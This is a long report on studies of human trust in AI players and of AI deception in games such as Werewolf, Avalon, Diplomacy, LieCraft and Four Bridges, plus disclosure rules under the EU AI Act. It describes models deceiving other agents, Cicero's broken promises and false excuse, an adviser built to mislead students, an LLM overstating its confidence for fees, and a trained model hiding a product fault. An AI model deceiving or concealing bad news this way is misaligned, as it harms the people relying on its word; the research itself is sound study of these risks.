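The type of task probably explains part of the disagreement. A chess puzzle has a right answer, and a teammate has no reason to hide it. To accept the AI's move, people only have to believe that it plays well, and most people believe that about chess computers. In the bargaining and trust games, the outcome depends on how the other player treats you, and people are less willing to rely on a machine for that. A player in Avalon has to judge both the AI's skill and its honesty. Ana might accept that an AI has correctly worked out the possible Evil pairs and still wonder whether it is telling her the truth.

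People also seem to feel less guilt about exploiting a machine. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) combined 146 studies in which people dealt with either a person or an equally capable artificial agent. The differences below are in standard deviations, and a negative number means people showed less of that response towards the agent.

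| Response | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Helping or sharing | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Moral engagement, including guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Reported trust | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Behavioural trust | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |

This evidence suggests that people are about as willing to rely on a machine as on a person, but much less willing to be kind to it. The bargaining study fits this pattern, since a smaller offer to the AI left more for everyone else. Wang and colleagues' cooperative agents also fit, since people could betray them without fear of being betrayed in return.

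Guilt can't explain everything, though, as the Stag Hunt shows. In the Konstanz version, both players get 8 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. A player who cooperates alone gets 1 and the other gets 5. If the partner cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating pays more when

$$8p+(1-p)>5p+4(1-p),\quad\text{that is, when } p>\tfrac{1}{2}$$

In this game, betraying a cooperative partner earns 5 instead of 8. People still cooperated six percentage points less with ChatGPT, almost the same drop as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where betraying a cooperative partner earns more. The most likely reason is that they doubted ChatGPT would cooperate. Good players in Avalon are in a similar position, because they want the same outcome and gain nothing by betraying each other.

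The drop in the Trust Game, from 74% to 62%, also conflicts with Zhou and colleagues' finding of almost no difference in behavioural trust. The drop is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is outside their 95% range. Their review covers only pairs. None of its studies used generative AI, and people may respond differently to ChatGPT than to the simpler agents and robots of earlier research. The side-by-side decisions in the Konstanz study may also have contributed.

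The trust people report in a partner may not predict how they treat it. People rated Wang and colleagues' cooperative agents as more trustworthy than human partners, yet cooperated less with the agents and broke more promises to them. In *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, Georganta and Ulfert (2024) had 127 people imagine a new colleague joining their team. People felt less emotional trust towards an AI colleague than a human one, but their confidence in the colleague's ability and their trusting behaviour didn't differ.

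Knowing more about AI does not necessarily lead people to trust it more. Past use of ChatGPT did not significantly reduce the penalty in the Konstanz games, although people who considered AI trustworthy penalised it less. People who use AI every day may trust it less than newcomers do because they have seen it fail more often.

### Honesty can cost cooperation

Together these results create a dilemma, because an AI that discloses that it is an AI may get less cooperation than the same AI passing as a person. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) showed this before LLMs became common. In the study, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with one partner, either a person or a learning algorithm. The researchers told about half the players the truth about their partner and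 told the rest the opposite.

The algorithm was better than people at sustaining cooperation, but only when it passed as human. Disclosing that it was an algorithm lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated its advantage. Players also cooperated less with people they believed to be bots. The distrust may have reinforced itself, because when a partner kept betraying the algorithm, it lowered its expectations and became less likely to aim for mutual cooperation.

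The researchers told another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but these players behaved much like those who had not received the advice. "No matter what the algorithm did, people just stuck to their prejudice," Talal Rahwan, one of the study's senior authors, said in Scientific American's *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots*.

Jiang and colleagues' results are more hopeful, perhaps because their bots were much more generous than people and icons helped selectors learn that bots were generous. Their experiments also show that concealing bots can lead people to make worse choices. In the first experiment, selectors couldn't see who was a bot, and they attributed people's stinginess to bots and bots' generosity to people. They expected about 13 points from people and 14 from bots, when the real figures were 11 and 19. As a result, they made the most profitable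 choice in 57% of rounds, compared with 68% in groups without bots. They would have done better by always picking whoever wrote the longer answer.

Concealment also makes consent difficult, because asking people for permission to let an AI pass as human would reveal the AI. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues therefore suggest that people would have to agree in advance to a general policy. Virginia Dignum, an AI ethics researcher who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that people should be able to find out afterwards.

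A social deduction game can meet both conditions fairly easily. In Eckhaus and colleagues' Mafia games, players knew beforehand that one of them was an AI and learned afterwards which one. The Konstanz results suggest that people might give every player the benefit of the doubt in such a game. But the Konstanz players had no conversation to judge by, while the Mafia players did, and about 60% of their guesses correctly named the AI. Once players decide who the AI is, they may start to treat that player differently, even if nobody has announced it.

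### What games with secret roles have tested

People who played with DeepRole or with Xu and colleagues' werewolf knew which player was the AI. Both AI players won about as often as a person in the same seat, or somewhat more often, so an AI can do well even when people know what it is. But neither trial included games in which the AI passed as human, so we can't tell whether it would have won more often without the label. GRAIL's trial concealed the AI players from everyone, so it can't show the label's effect either. A fair test in Avalon would have to assign the labels at random, as Godazgar and colleagues did, and then compare how often Good players approve teams that include someone labelled AI with how often they approve other teams.

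Repeated play removed a bias in Jiang and colleagues' study, but it might not do so in Avalon. Their selectors learned that bots returned more money, which was true in every round. Avalon deals new roles each game, so people can learn from past games how well an AI plays, but not which side it is on in the current one.

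## What do these games show about trust in AI outside the game?

In Patel's Blood on the Clocktower games, GPT-6 Astra planned a deception around what another player would come to believe. Trust outside a game depends on both what a model can do (its capability) and what it tends to do when it has a choice (its propensity). The games show only that Astra can plan such a deception, so they are little evidence of whether it would mislead somebody who asked it for advice.

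### Why a werewolf's lies prove so little

Social deduction games resemble committees and negotiations. Some people hide their motives, everyone tries to persuade everyone else, and the group has to decide before it knows who was honest. Tests that ask a model one question at a time leave all this out. A model that keeps up a false story for a whole game has also shown that it is capable of doing so. Failure is weaker evidence about capability, since better instructions or a newer model might change the result. But most of the successes were against other AI players, and Gemini 3 Flash's poor record against people in So Long Sucker shows that such success may not carry over to games with people.

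Games are much worse evidence of an AI's propensity to lie outside the game. A werewolf is supposed to lie, the other players have agreed to it, and anyone who believes the lie loses only a game. Honest play is equally weak evidence, because an ordinary villager usually has nothing to gain by lying.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that a model told to play a deceptive character may only be following an instruction inside a fiction. They also distinguish deliberate deception from a learned reflex, such as a dog whining at the door because whining gets it into the garden. To tell the two apart, researchers can change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes, as they could with Alex's offer in Clocktower. But a model that passes this test while playing a werewolf has only shown that it can lie skilfully when its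 role requires it.

### A negotiator built to be honest

Meta's Cicero is a better test because it had no assigned role that required lying. In Diplomacy, players negotiate in private and then all reveal their moves at once, and nothing forces them to keep a promise. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero's messages were tied to its plans. A planning program predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's moves. A language model then wrote messages to fit those moves and the moves Cicero was trying to get the recipient to make. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or would weaken Cicero's position, for instance by revealing an attack to its victim. Cicero could therefore send honest messages while withholding a lot of information.

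Cicero played 40 online games against 82 people. Meta had not told them that Cicero was an AI. It averaged 25.8% of the available score, and its opponents averaged 12.4%. Bakhtin and colleagues call its dialogue "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* went further and said that Cicero "always plays straight".

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read the game transcripts and called Cicero "an expert liar" in *AI Deception*. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England to defend it there, and reported back to Germany once England believed the promise. In another game, it attacked Russia after a non-aggression agreement, and explained that it had expected Russia to betray it. After a technical fault took it offline for ten minutes, it told a player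 it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Both descriptions have some truth, because a message can match the sender's plan without binding the sender to it. Cicero recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message and played the latest version at the end of the turn, so a sincere promise could be out of date a minute later. For future turns, the moves behind its messages came from a model that imitated people, so a long-term promise had even less to do with what Cicero would do. Bakhtin and colleagues also acknowledge that Cicero did not consider how its messages would affect its relationships over the rest of the game, so its planning ignored the long-term consequences of breaking its word.

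This could explain the attack on Russia, but the promise to England is harder to excuse, since Cicero had already arranged the invasion. The promise may have been an error, as experts judged that about 7% of Cicero's unfiltered messages contradicted its plan. Park and colleagues would still count a regular pattern of such messages as deception. Under their definition, a system deceives if it systematically produces false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not it has beliefs or goals of its own. That definition is sensible for anyone deciding whether to rely on a promise, because England loses the North Sea whether or not Cicero meant to mislead it.

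Cicero learned to write from human players' messages, and people do make such excuses, so its claim to have a girlfriend may not have been part of any plan. But the claim was a falsehood about who was playing, which goes beyond the lies about alliances that Diplomacy players expect.

Despite these examples, Cicero seems to have kept its promises about as well as the people it played with. In the two dozen games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, they used a program to compare the moves players promised with the moves they made. The program flagged a broken commitment in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other, and they concluded that people were more deceptive. But Cicero wrote about twice as many messages per game as a person did, so the published counts work out at about 1.3 broken commitments per game for each Cicero player and 1.4 for each person.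 These figures are rough, because only about half of the cases the program flagged were real.

The players thought otherwise, marking 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They also lied to Cicero more often. Wongkamjan and colleagues report deliberate lie rates of 3.7% for messages to Cicero and 0.6% for messages to people, but they divided both counts by all the messages people sent. Dividing by the messages sent to each kind of player gives 5.3% and 2.0%, a smaller ratio but still a large one.

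People were poor at spotting lies in any case. They marked 162 of the 2,276 messages between people as lies, but only five of those were among the 45 that the senders had marked as lies. Marking 162 messages at random would have caught about three.

Cicero won 20 of these 24 games, but its messages did little to help it win. When Cicero suggested a move that a person hadn't planned, the person made that move 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% when the suggestion came from another person. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which some copies could send messages and the rest were silent. Copies that sent meaningful messages ended with at most 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that count as points) than copies that sent random messages from old games. By comparison, starting as France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres.

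Messages may affect copies of Cicero less than they affect people, and a person who received random messages would probably look for another ally. Still, the results support the computer scientist Jonathan Gratch, who questioned in USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* how much the dialogue had contributed to Cicero's success. Cicero's win rate is only weak evidence that it could persuade people, though it is strong evidence that it could plan.

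### Letting the model choose its side

Game designers use the term "magic circle" for a space in which players suspend the normal rules of social life. A model that recognises a familiar game may likewise behave as it wouldn't elsewhere. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new hidden-role game to avoid this problem. At the start of each of three missions, five players secretly choose to be Cooperators or Defectors. Defectors learn everybody's role and gain points by sabotaging the mission without getting caught. The same rules come with ten different stories, including a fantasy quest and a hospital where Defectors secretly give some patients priority over others.

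The researchers ran more than 1,000 games among 12 models from 2025 or earlier. The table shows how often five of the models chose to cooperate.

| Model | Fantasy quest | Financial crisis | Hospital | All ten stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 99% | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 90% | 97% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12% | 83% | 79% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 15% | 36% | 53% |
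| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 13% | 29% | 20% |

Some models seem to treat a game as a magic circle, separate from real life. On average, the 12 models defected about 40% of the time in the fantasy quest and about 25% in the eight realistic stories where defecting is the unethical choice. (In the tenth story, the group are criminals, and defecting means siding with the police.) But Gemma 3 27B defected more in the realistic stories than in the quest. Its cooperation rate ranged from 12% to 100% depending on the story, so it is hard to say that it has a general propensity to cooperate or defect.

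The models' willingness to deceive also didn't match their skill at it. Claude 3.7 defected least often but was the most successful when it did, while Gemini 2.5 Flash defected most often and was less effective. Claude's skill rating comes from a narrow sample, though, since about nine in ten of its defections were in the fantasy and criminal stories. Some versions of the open models whose tendency to refuse requests had been removed defected far more often, but they were worse at achieving their goals.

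Olson and colleagues go too far in concluding that all the models are willing to act unethically, because LieCraft is still a game that players try to win. The researchers set the points so that a lone Defector could expect to score between three and ten points more than a Cooperator, to make up for the risk. A model that defects may only have worked out which option scores higher. LieCraft measures whether a model will accept a deceptive role for points. This is better evidence of a propensity to deceive than how a model plays a werewolf role it was dealt, but the situation is still quite different from ordinary use.

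*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) removed the deceptive role. Four AI agents in a Minecraft world each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms hold food worth two points to an agent alone, one point each to two agents and nothing to a larger group. An agent that enters the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. Only one agent knows which room that is, and nobody tells it to lie or to keep the secret. If it warns the others and they spread out as well as they can, two agents must share a room, so each agent averages 1.5 points. If one of the others enters the death room, the remaining three can get two points each. The informed agent can therefore gain about half a point on average by deceiving the others.

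Eight leading models from 2026 deceived the other agents in 73% of runs. GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 6% of its runs, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in every run. Casey and colleagues define deception broadly, to include silence, which was Grok's usual method, but Opus 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its runs.

The researchers then told all four agents that one of them knew the death room, which sharply reduced deception in six of the eight models. Smith and colleagues recommend this kind of test. The result suggests that the models took account of what the other agents might suspect, although the extra sentence may also have worked as a hint to speak up. Telling the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal changed the behaviour of only one model. The other models may have given little weight to the harm or recognised that nobody in Minecraft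 really dies.

Anthropic's models appear to be the most honest players in LieCraft and among the least honest in *Four Bridges*. The two studies used different Claude models and different definitions of honesty, so the difference doesn't show that Claude became less honest. LieCraft also labels the dishonest option clearly, whereas in *Four Bridges* a model can end up acting dishonestly by suggesting a room. But if a reputation for honesty doesn't carry over from one game to another, it would be unwise to assume that it carries over to settings outside games, such as a hospital.

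### An adviser nobody suspects

Werewolf players know that somebody is lying to them, whereas people who ask an AI for advice usually assume that it is trying to help. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when that assumption is wrong. They had 75 students play 25 rounds of trivia in teams of three, with an AI adviser that turned malicious partway through without the students' knowledge.

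In each round the students answered a question alone, saw the adviser's answer and discussed it. Each student then divided one point among the three students and the adviser according to how much they trusted each answer. The team's score was the total given to correct answers. For example, if all three gave the adviser 0.4 and each student 0.2, and only one student was right, the team got 0.6 out of a possible 3. This is a good measure of behavioural trust because misplaced trust immediately lowers the team's score.

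For the first ten rounds, the adviser was right 75% of the time. For the last 15, it used a model of how the students' trust would respond to choose when to mislead the team. Twelve teams faced a version based on psychological theory, and 13 faced one trained on data from people. Both groups scored lower than predicted from their first ten rounds, but the shortfall was statistically significant only for the version trained on data (p < 0.01, compared with p = 0.12 for the theory-based version).

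The students noticed the adviser's mistakes and gave its answers fewer points as those mistakes accumulated, most clearly with the more harmful version. But Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this came too late, after the adviser had done significant harm. The teams also failed to shift their trust towards their best member or away from their worst, perhaps because their members were too similar in skill.

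The experiment had no teams whose adviser stayed helpful for all 25 rounds, and none whose adviser made the same number of mistakes at random. We therefore can't tell how much of the harm came from the timing of the wrong answers and how much from their number. The students also saw the correct answer after every round, an advantage many users lack. Someone who takes an AI's advice on a career or an investment may wait years to find out whether it was good.

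The researchers made the adviser malicious, so their result doesn't show how often AI advisers are malicious. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) gave an LLM a more ordinary incentive, a fee each time a simulated user assigned it a task. The LLM had to state how confident it was, and the researchers told it its true chance of success, so it couldn't be overconfident by mistake. It still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. Nobody had given it a secret role or told it to lie, and a commercial assistant could easily face a similar incentive.

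Another AI might be able to spot a malicious adviser sooner than people do. In *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) gave LLM observers records of the trivia games without the questions. With ten rounds to examine, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 correctly told helpful from malicious behaviour about 81% and 82% of the time, while GPT-4o did no better than guessing. Five rounds were nearly as informative as ten. Given only one round, every model without extra training always judged the adviser harmless. After training on 50 single rounds, GPT-4.1-mini caught every malicious round but also raised false alarms. Accusing the adviser only after three alarms gave about 78% accuracy.

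The ten-round figures come from only 50 samples, two per team, so an observer measured at 81% accuracy could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 70% to 92%. The observers also read the students' chat and saw how they divided their points, so they may partly have been detecting that the students had grown suspicious. In that case, they would give little early warning. The paper is inconsistent about whether the observers saw the correct answers. If they did, they could have just counted mistakes.

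Half the samples in the experiment were malicious, so even 80% accuracy would be much less useful outside it. Suppose one adviser in 100 is malicious, and an observer is right 80% of the time about both kinds. Among 10,000 advisers, the observer would flag 80 malicious ones and 1,980 honest ones, so only about 4% of its accusations would be right. Similarly, two players in five are Evil in Avalon, so people who carry over the level of suspicion that wins games there would reject a great deal of honest advice.

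### What carries over from training

Social games would be more than a way to measure models if playing them made a model better at cooperating or deceiving elsewhere. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most detailed test of this so far. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on Werewolf and two other hidden-role games. The model first imitated turns from games that stronger models had won, then learned by reinforcement, with a reward that depended on winning or losing and a penalty for unreadable moves.

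Training raised the model's win rate against the much larger Gemma 3 27B from 33% to 81% on the three games used in training, and from 39% to 54% on three games it had never played, including *The Resistance*. The 54% is a best case, because the researchers chose the stage of training that did best on the new games. A repeat of the same training scored 38% at that stage, and ten runs of a lighter version averaged 46%. With more training, the main run's win rate on the new games fell to 45%.

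The gains depended on which side the model played. The next table combines the results from all six games. The majority side has to find the hidden players. Qwen3.8-27B is an opponent the model never played against in training.

| Side and opponent | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, against Gemma | 26% | 44% | 61% |
| Majority, against Qwen3.8 | 31% | 41% | 57% |
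| Hidden, against Gemma | 46% | 52% | 74% |
| Hidden, against Qwen3.8 | 27% | 38% | 38% |

The majority side learned skills from reinforcement that worked just as well against a new opponent. It called for votes on named players more often and voted for hidden players more accurately, and the seer in Werewolf revealed more of what it knew. The hidden side also improved a great deal against Gemma, but none of its gain from reinforcement carried over to Qwen3.8, so it seems to have learned how to fool Gemma in particular.

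So cooperation transferred better than deception, but the tests changed only the opponents and the games, and the trained model always filled every seat on its own team. In one Werewolf game, the seer accused two players and the other three villagers repeated the accusation word for word. Even Shirley repeated the complaint that someone was targeting Shirley. All four voted out a werewolf. Copies of one model can win this way, but a human villager might reasonably become suspicious of the other three. The study by He and colleagues had no human players, so we don't know whether the model became a better partner for people.

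Training had less encouraging results in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), where rewarding models only for winning did not reliably make them better players. A reward for identifying hidden teams worked better, raising one model's accuracy in Avalon from about 55% to 78%. Models also learned to steer other players' votes, but that depended more on a carefully designed reward. He and colleagues may have done better with a simple reward because their model had already imitated good players and because they replayed each deal eight times, which makes it easier to separate good play from luck. Both studies suggest that learning to read other players carries over more readily than learning to influence them.

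The hidden side also lied differently after reinforcement, telling fewer outright falsehoods (8% of its messages, down from 13%) and more often accusing players it knew to be innocent (34%, up from 22%). Players can easily check a false statement about a vote, but they cannot immediately disprove a suspicion.

He and his colleagues then tested the model outside the games, in 290 conversations where an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zip on a product it is selling. Another AI played the customer. Before any training, the model lied outright in 62% of conversations. This fell to 47% after imitation and 31% after the longest reinforcement training. But during reinforcement, partial lies, in which it concealed the problem or gave an evasive answer, rose from 27% to 45%. The model was fully truthful about as often after imitation (26%) as at the end (24%). If only outright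 lies were counted, reinforcement would seem to have made the model more honest, but it was no more likely to tell the customer about the problem.

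## How should groups of people and AI agents be designed?

How an AI agent should be designed depends on what the group is for. An AI werewolf has to mislead people, but a sales assistant that hides a faulty zip does harm. A games company wants an enjoyable opponent, a villager wants a useful ally, a researcher wants a valid experiment, and office workers want a trustworthy colleague. A design setting that suits one of them can be wrong for another. Most of the evidence comes from one or two studies per setting.

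### Who should know about the AI?

A designer can tell people nothing, tell them that an AI is present, or tell them which player it is. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has limited this choice since 2 August 2026. Providers of AI systems that talk directly to people must design them so that people know from the first interaction that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. This also applies to companies outside the EU that offer such systems there. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A separate duty to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content has covered older systems too since 2 December 2026, but players can't see those marks, so they don't replace the notice.

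The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit the exception for obvious cases to those that leave an average person with almost no doubt that they are interacting with an AI. One example is an AI character in a single-player video game, where no other person could be taking part. A mixed game includes other people, so the exception is unlikely to apply to an unlabelled AI player.

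Telling players only that an AI is present is probably not enough for a commercial game. In its guidelines, the European Commission says that people should know when the particular counterpart they are dealing with is artificial, and that a general notice such as "Services on this website use AI" is not enough on its own. It also expects an AI to disclose what it is when somebody asks. An AI in an online Mafia game would therefore have to answer "Are you the bot?" truthfully, although it could still lie about being in the mafia. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) delays their application until they are formally adopted in all languages, but the duty in the Act itself already applies.

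The Act excludes AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The European Commission's example is a study that tests whether people can tell an AI from a human in spoken conversation. Research ethics and data protection rules still apply to the study, and anyone who later offers the same system to the public must disclose that it is an AI.

Those rules matter most when a study hides its AI players. *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) put 905 people into online groups of three, some of which included one or two AI teammates. People consented to a study of online collaboration without learning that AI might be involved, and the agents were told never to reveal that they were AI. Afterwards the researchers disclosed the AI teammates, explained why they had hidden them and offered support. They received no complaints, but that doesn't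 show everyone would have agreed to take part had they known. Letting people withdraw their data after the debrief would give them some of that choice back.

People could hardly tell their AI teammates from their human ones. They correctly identified 30.8% of their AI teammates as AI, but also mistook 27.6% of their human teammates for AI.

For most experiments with secret roles, the best compromise seems to be to tell players beforehand that an AI is taking part and reveal afterwards which player it was, as Eckhaus and colleagues did. A commercial game in the EU should identify the AI player from the start, even though people in bargaining games were less generous to players labelled as AI.

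### When and how should it speak?

In a group chat, an agent needs a rule for when to write. The Mafia agent that Eckhaus and colleagues built read the chat before deciding. Yan and colleagues tried fixed turns, fixed intervals and replies triggered by other people's messages before settling on a simpler rule. Each agent checked the chat about every 25 seconds and had a 50% chance of writing each time, or about 12 messages in a ten-minute discussion. No agent could write more than three messages in a row. In a pilot, participants rated the agents 5.4 out of 7 on average for seeming human, but there were only 15 participants and no human teammates for comparison.

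A random timer suits an experiment because it keeps an agent's timing from depending on its personality, but it would work less well in Werewolf. If Ana accused the agent, it would have a one in eight chance of staying silent at its next three checks, usually for more than a minute. The other players could easily take that silence as a sign of guilt.

Agents' messages also need a firm length limit. The agents in this experiment wrote longer messages than people did, and so did the Mafia agent, even though it was told to be brief. A limit built into the program would be more reliable than an instruction, but it could cut off reasons that a teammate needs.

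Speaking aloud is closer to how people play around a table, but converting text to speech adds a delay. In *Verbal Werewolf* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the AI players ran on DeepSeek V3, and a second program reduced this delay by converting each half-sentence into speech while the model was still writing the rest.

Suppose a speech has eight half-sentences, and each takes two seconds to produce and three seconds to play. If the program waits until the whole speech is ready, the players wait 16 seconds in silence. With streaming, the AI player starts speaking after two seconds and continues without gaps, because each piece is ready before the previous one ends. Streaming would help much less with a reasoning model that thinks for over a minute before its first word, as DeepSeek-R1 often did in the tests of GRAIL.

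Fan and colleagues noticed a slight delay only in the first few sentences of a discussion. Their abstract says that the system "significantly improves user engagement" compared with text-only games, but they didn't test this. They made only informal observations, with no user study or published delay times. We therefore don't know whether people enjoy spoken games more, or whether they mistake the system's pauses for signs of lying.

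Streaming also makes mistakes harder to stop, because the AI player starts talking before the program can check the whole statement for an error or an accidental confession. The werewolf agent that Xu and colleagues tested sometimes revealed its role by accident.

Fan and colleagues gave the AI players the names and cloned voices of eight celebrities, and one version of DeepSeek V3 began to judge players by the celebrities' reputations. For instance, it could find Jack Ma suspicious because he was a businessman and Jay Chou less so because he was a respected musician. Changing the instructions didn't stop this. Human players might have similar prejudices, so invented names and unfamiliar voices are safer. In the EU, a convincing imitation of a real person's voice may also count as a deepfake that needs its own label.

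### Should it explain itself?

An agent that gives no reasons can frustrate the people it plays with. In *A Study of AI Agent Commitment in One Night Ultimate Werewolf* (Eger and Martens, 2019), AI players voted according to their own estimate of who the werewolves were, without fully sharing that estimate. About a quarter of the written comments from human players mentioned confusion about those votes.

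One solution would be to show everyone the agent's beliefs, such as the suspicion score that GRAIL keeps for each player, but this would also help the werewolves. If an AI seer checked Ben at night and found that he was a werewolf, its score for him would jump to 100%. No public evidence could justify that score, so the werewolves would realize that the agent was the seer and kill it next. Even a plain villager's scores would show the werewolves which of them was under suspicion and which innocent player would be easiest to frame.

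Explanations based on public facts are safer. For example, using the failed missions to clear Eve helps her teammates without exposing private information. But enemies can still learn how the agent reasons from this explanation. If the agent always becomes less suspicious of players after they vote against a bad team, Evil players will start voting that way.

A display is harder to design when the AI is a werewolf. Honest scores would reveal its partner, and showing scores only for AI villagers would reveal the AI werewolves. The program could display what a plain villager would believe, but people might trust the display because it is part of the software, and they have only agreed to be lied to by other players.

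It therefore seems best to let the agent argue in the chat like anyone else, but to hide its scores during the game and show them afterwards. This advice is based on how the games work. To test it directly, researchers could show the same agent's scores during some games and hide them during others, then compare how well its human allies and enemies did.

### Should it stick to its story?

In One Night Ultimate Werewolf, an honest player may need to change their story, which people often treat as a sign of lying. Some roles can swap other players' cards during the night, and each player wins or loses according to the card they end up with. Suppose Ana starts as a werewolf and Ben then says he swapped her card with another player's. If she believes him, she will think she is now on the village's side and have good reason to admit that she started as a werewolf.

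Eger and Martens varied how readily AI players changed their plans. Each game had one person and four AI players of the same type. They took seven turns to speak, using ready-made statements. An AI player planned a series of statements to achieve a goal, such as convincing the others that it was a villager. It rated a plan by how strongly it expected the others to believe the result.

The "capricious" type took whichever plan looked best each turn. The "balanced" type switched only if a new plan scored higher than the current plan had scored when it was adopted. The "fanatical" type never switched. Each type received 21 to 26 comments, and the table also shows how many of them raised each complaint.

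| Type | Usual changes of plan per game | Confusing votes | Unanswered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capricious | 2 to 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Balanced | 1 to 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Fanatical | 0 | 1 | 8 |

The 71 participants gave the three types similar average ratings for skill, fun and how much sense their actions made, but the types differed in how often they did very well or very badly. People tended to believe either all of a fanatical player's statements or none of them. A fixed plan works perfectly unless something contradicts it, in which case it looks absurd. The balanced players had fewer results at either extreme.

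The published p-values make these differences look more certain than they are, because the same person could play up to three games and the tests seem to treat every game as independent. The survey measured impressions, so it can't show which type was the most useful ally.

A balanced agent is the safer choice for a teammate. It should also explain why it has changed its mind, for instance by pointing to Ben's claim about the swapped card. LLM agents also change their stories by mistake, which these older agents couldn't do in the same way. Checking each new message against a list of the agent's earlier claims should prevent some of these mistakes.

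### Should it be supportive or contrarian?

In August and September 2025, Yan and colleagues studied groups in which no member was secretly working against the others. Each group spent ten minutes discussing one of three tasks: ranking items for survival in the cold, deciding what a self-driving car should do in a deadly dilemma, or inventing a film plot. Supportive AI teammates encouraged people and looked for agreement. Contrarian ones questioned assumptions and disagreed, though they were supposed to stay constructive.

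One contrarian AI lowered a group's score on a questionnaire about psychological safety, which includes whether it feels safe to take a risk in the team, by 0.67 standard deviations compared with all-human groups, and two lowered it by 0.88. A supportive AI did not reliably make people feel safer. Raters who didn't know which groups included AI judged discussions with one contrarian to be 0.86 standard deviations worse, and those with one supportive AI to be 0.59 better.

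These figures may not apply to all three tasks. The statistical model allowed the effects to differ between tasks. Its degrees of freedom, which reflect how many groups inform an estimate, are only about 50 to 70, although the study had 572 groups. That range is consistent with the number of groups that did a single task, probably the film plot. In that task, the median safety score was about 40 out of 49 with supportive AI, 35 with one contrarian and 33 with two.

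The contrarian did better in the survival task, which has an expert answer. After the discussion, people who had worked with one contrarian AI and another person improved their own rankings by 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups. But people who had worked with two supportive AIs also improved more than those in all-human groups, by 0.62 standard deviations, so disagreement may not have been the cause. The AI teammates may just have had more information about surviving in the cold.

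Yan and colleagues argue that disclosure alone can't remove these effects, because the effects persisted when they adjusted for how well people detected the AI. But hardly anyone could detect it reliably, and the experiment had no groups that knew about the AI. People might find criticism from an openly labelled AI easier to ignore.

In Werewolf, a contrarian agent might discourage a hesitant villager from mentioning the one fact that exposes a werewolf. An agent that supports everyone may support the werewolves too, just as the Llama agents let Evil players join missions. A sensible agent would be friendly to the speaker but strict about the evidence, saying, for example, "That's worth checking, but Dev wasn't on that mission." Its manner should also stay the same whatever its role, or players will learn to infer its role from its tone.

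### What should it record?

A record can help people find out why an agent made a bad decision. Gao and colleagues, who gave LLM agents a running estimate of everyone's role in nine-player Werewolf, also stored each estimate, the event that changed it and the move the agent then made. The factorised version of their program updates the estimate that a player has a given role like this:

$$\operatorname{logit}(b_{\text{new}})=\operatorname{logit}(b_{\text{old}})+w\,d\,c$$

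$b$ is a probability, and its logit is the logarithm of the odds. The weight $w$ is the strength of that kind of evidence, $d$ is its direction for the role in question, and $c$ is how credible the observer finds the source.

Suppose a self-declared seer accuses Dev, who has a 37.5% chance of being a werewolf, with $w=1.5$ and $d=1$. Dev's chance rises to about 67% if the observer gives the seer a credibility of 0.8, but only to 45% if the credibility is 0.2. Anyone reading the record can see that the difference came from trust in the seer. Gao and colleagues chose the real weights by hand, so the estimates are easy to trace but not necessarily accurate.

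The program flags a deviation when an agent's choice differs from the one its estimate recommends. Some deviations are mistakes, but others are good decisions based on evidence the estimate left out, or deliberate tactics, such as a werewolf voting against its partner. The agents rarely followed the top recommendation, so flagging every deviation would mark nearly four in five of these decisions, and many of the flags would be false alarms. When only the village's agents received estimates, the top suspect was a real werewolf 49% of the time, compared with about 37.5% by chance. It would be more useful to flag a deviation only when the estimate rates one suspect as much more likely than the rest to be a werewolf.

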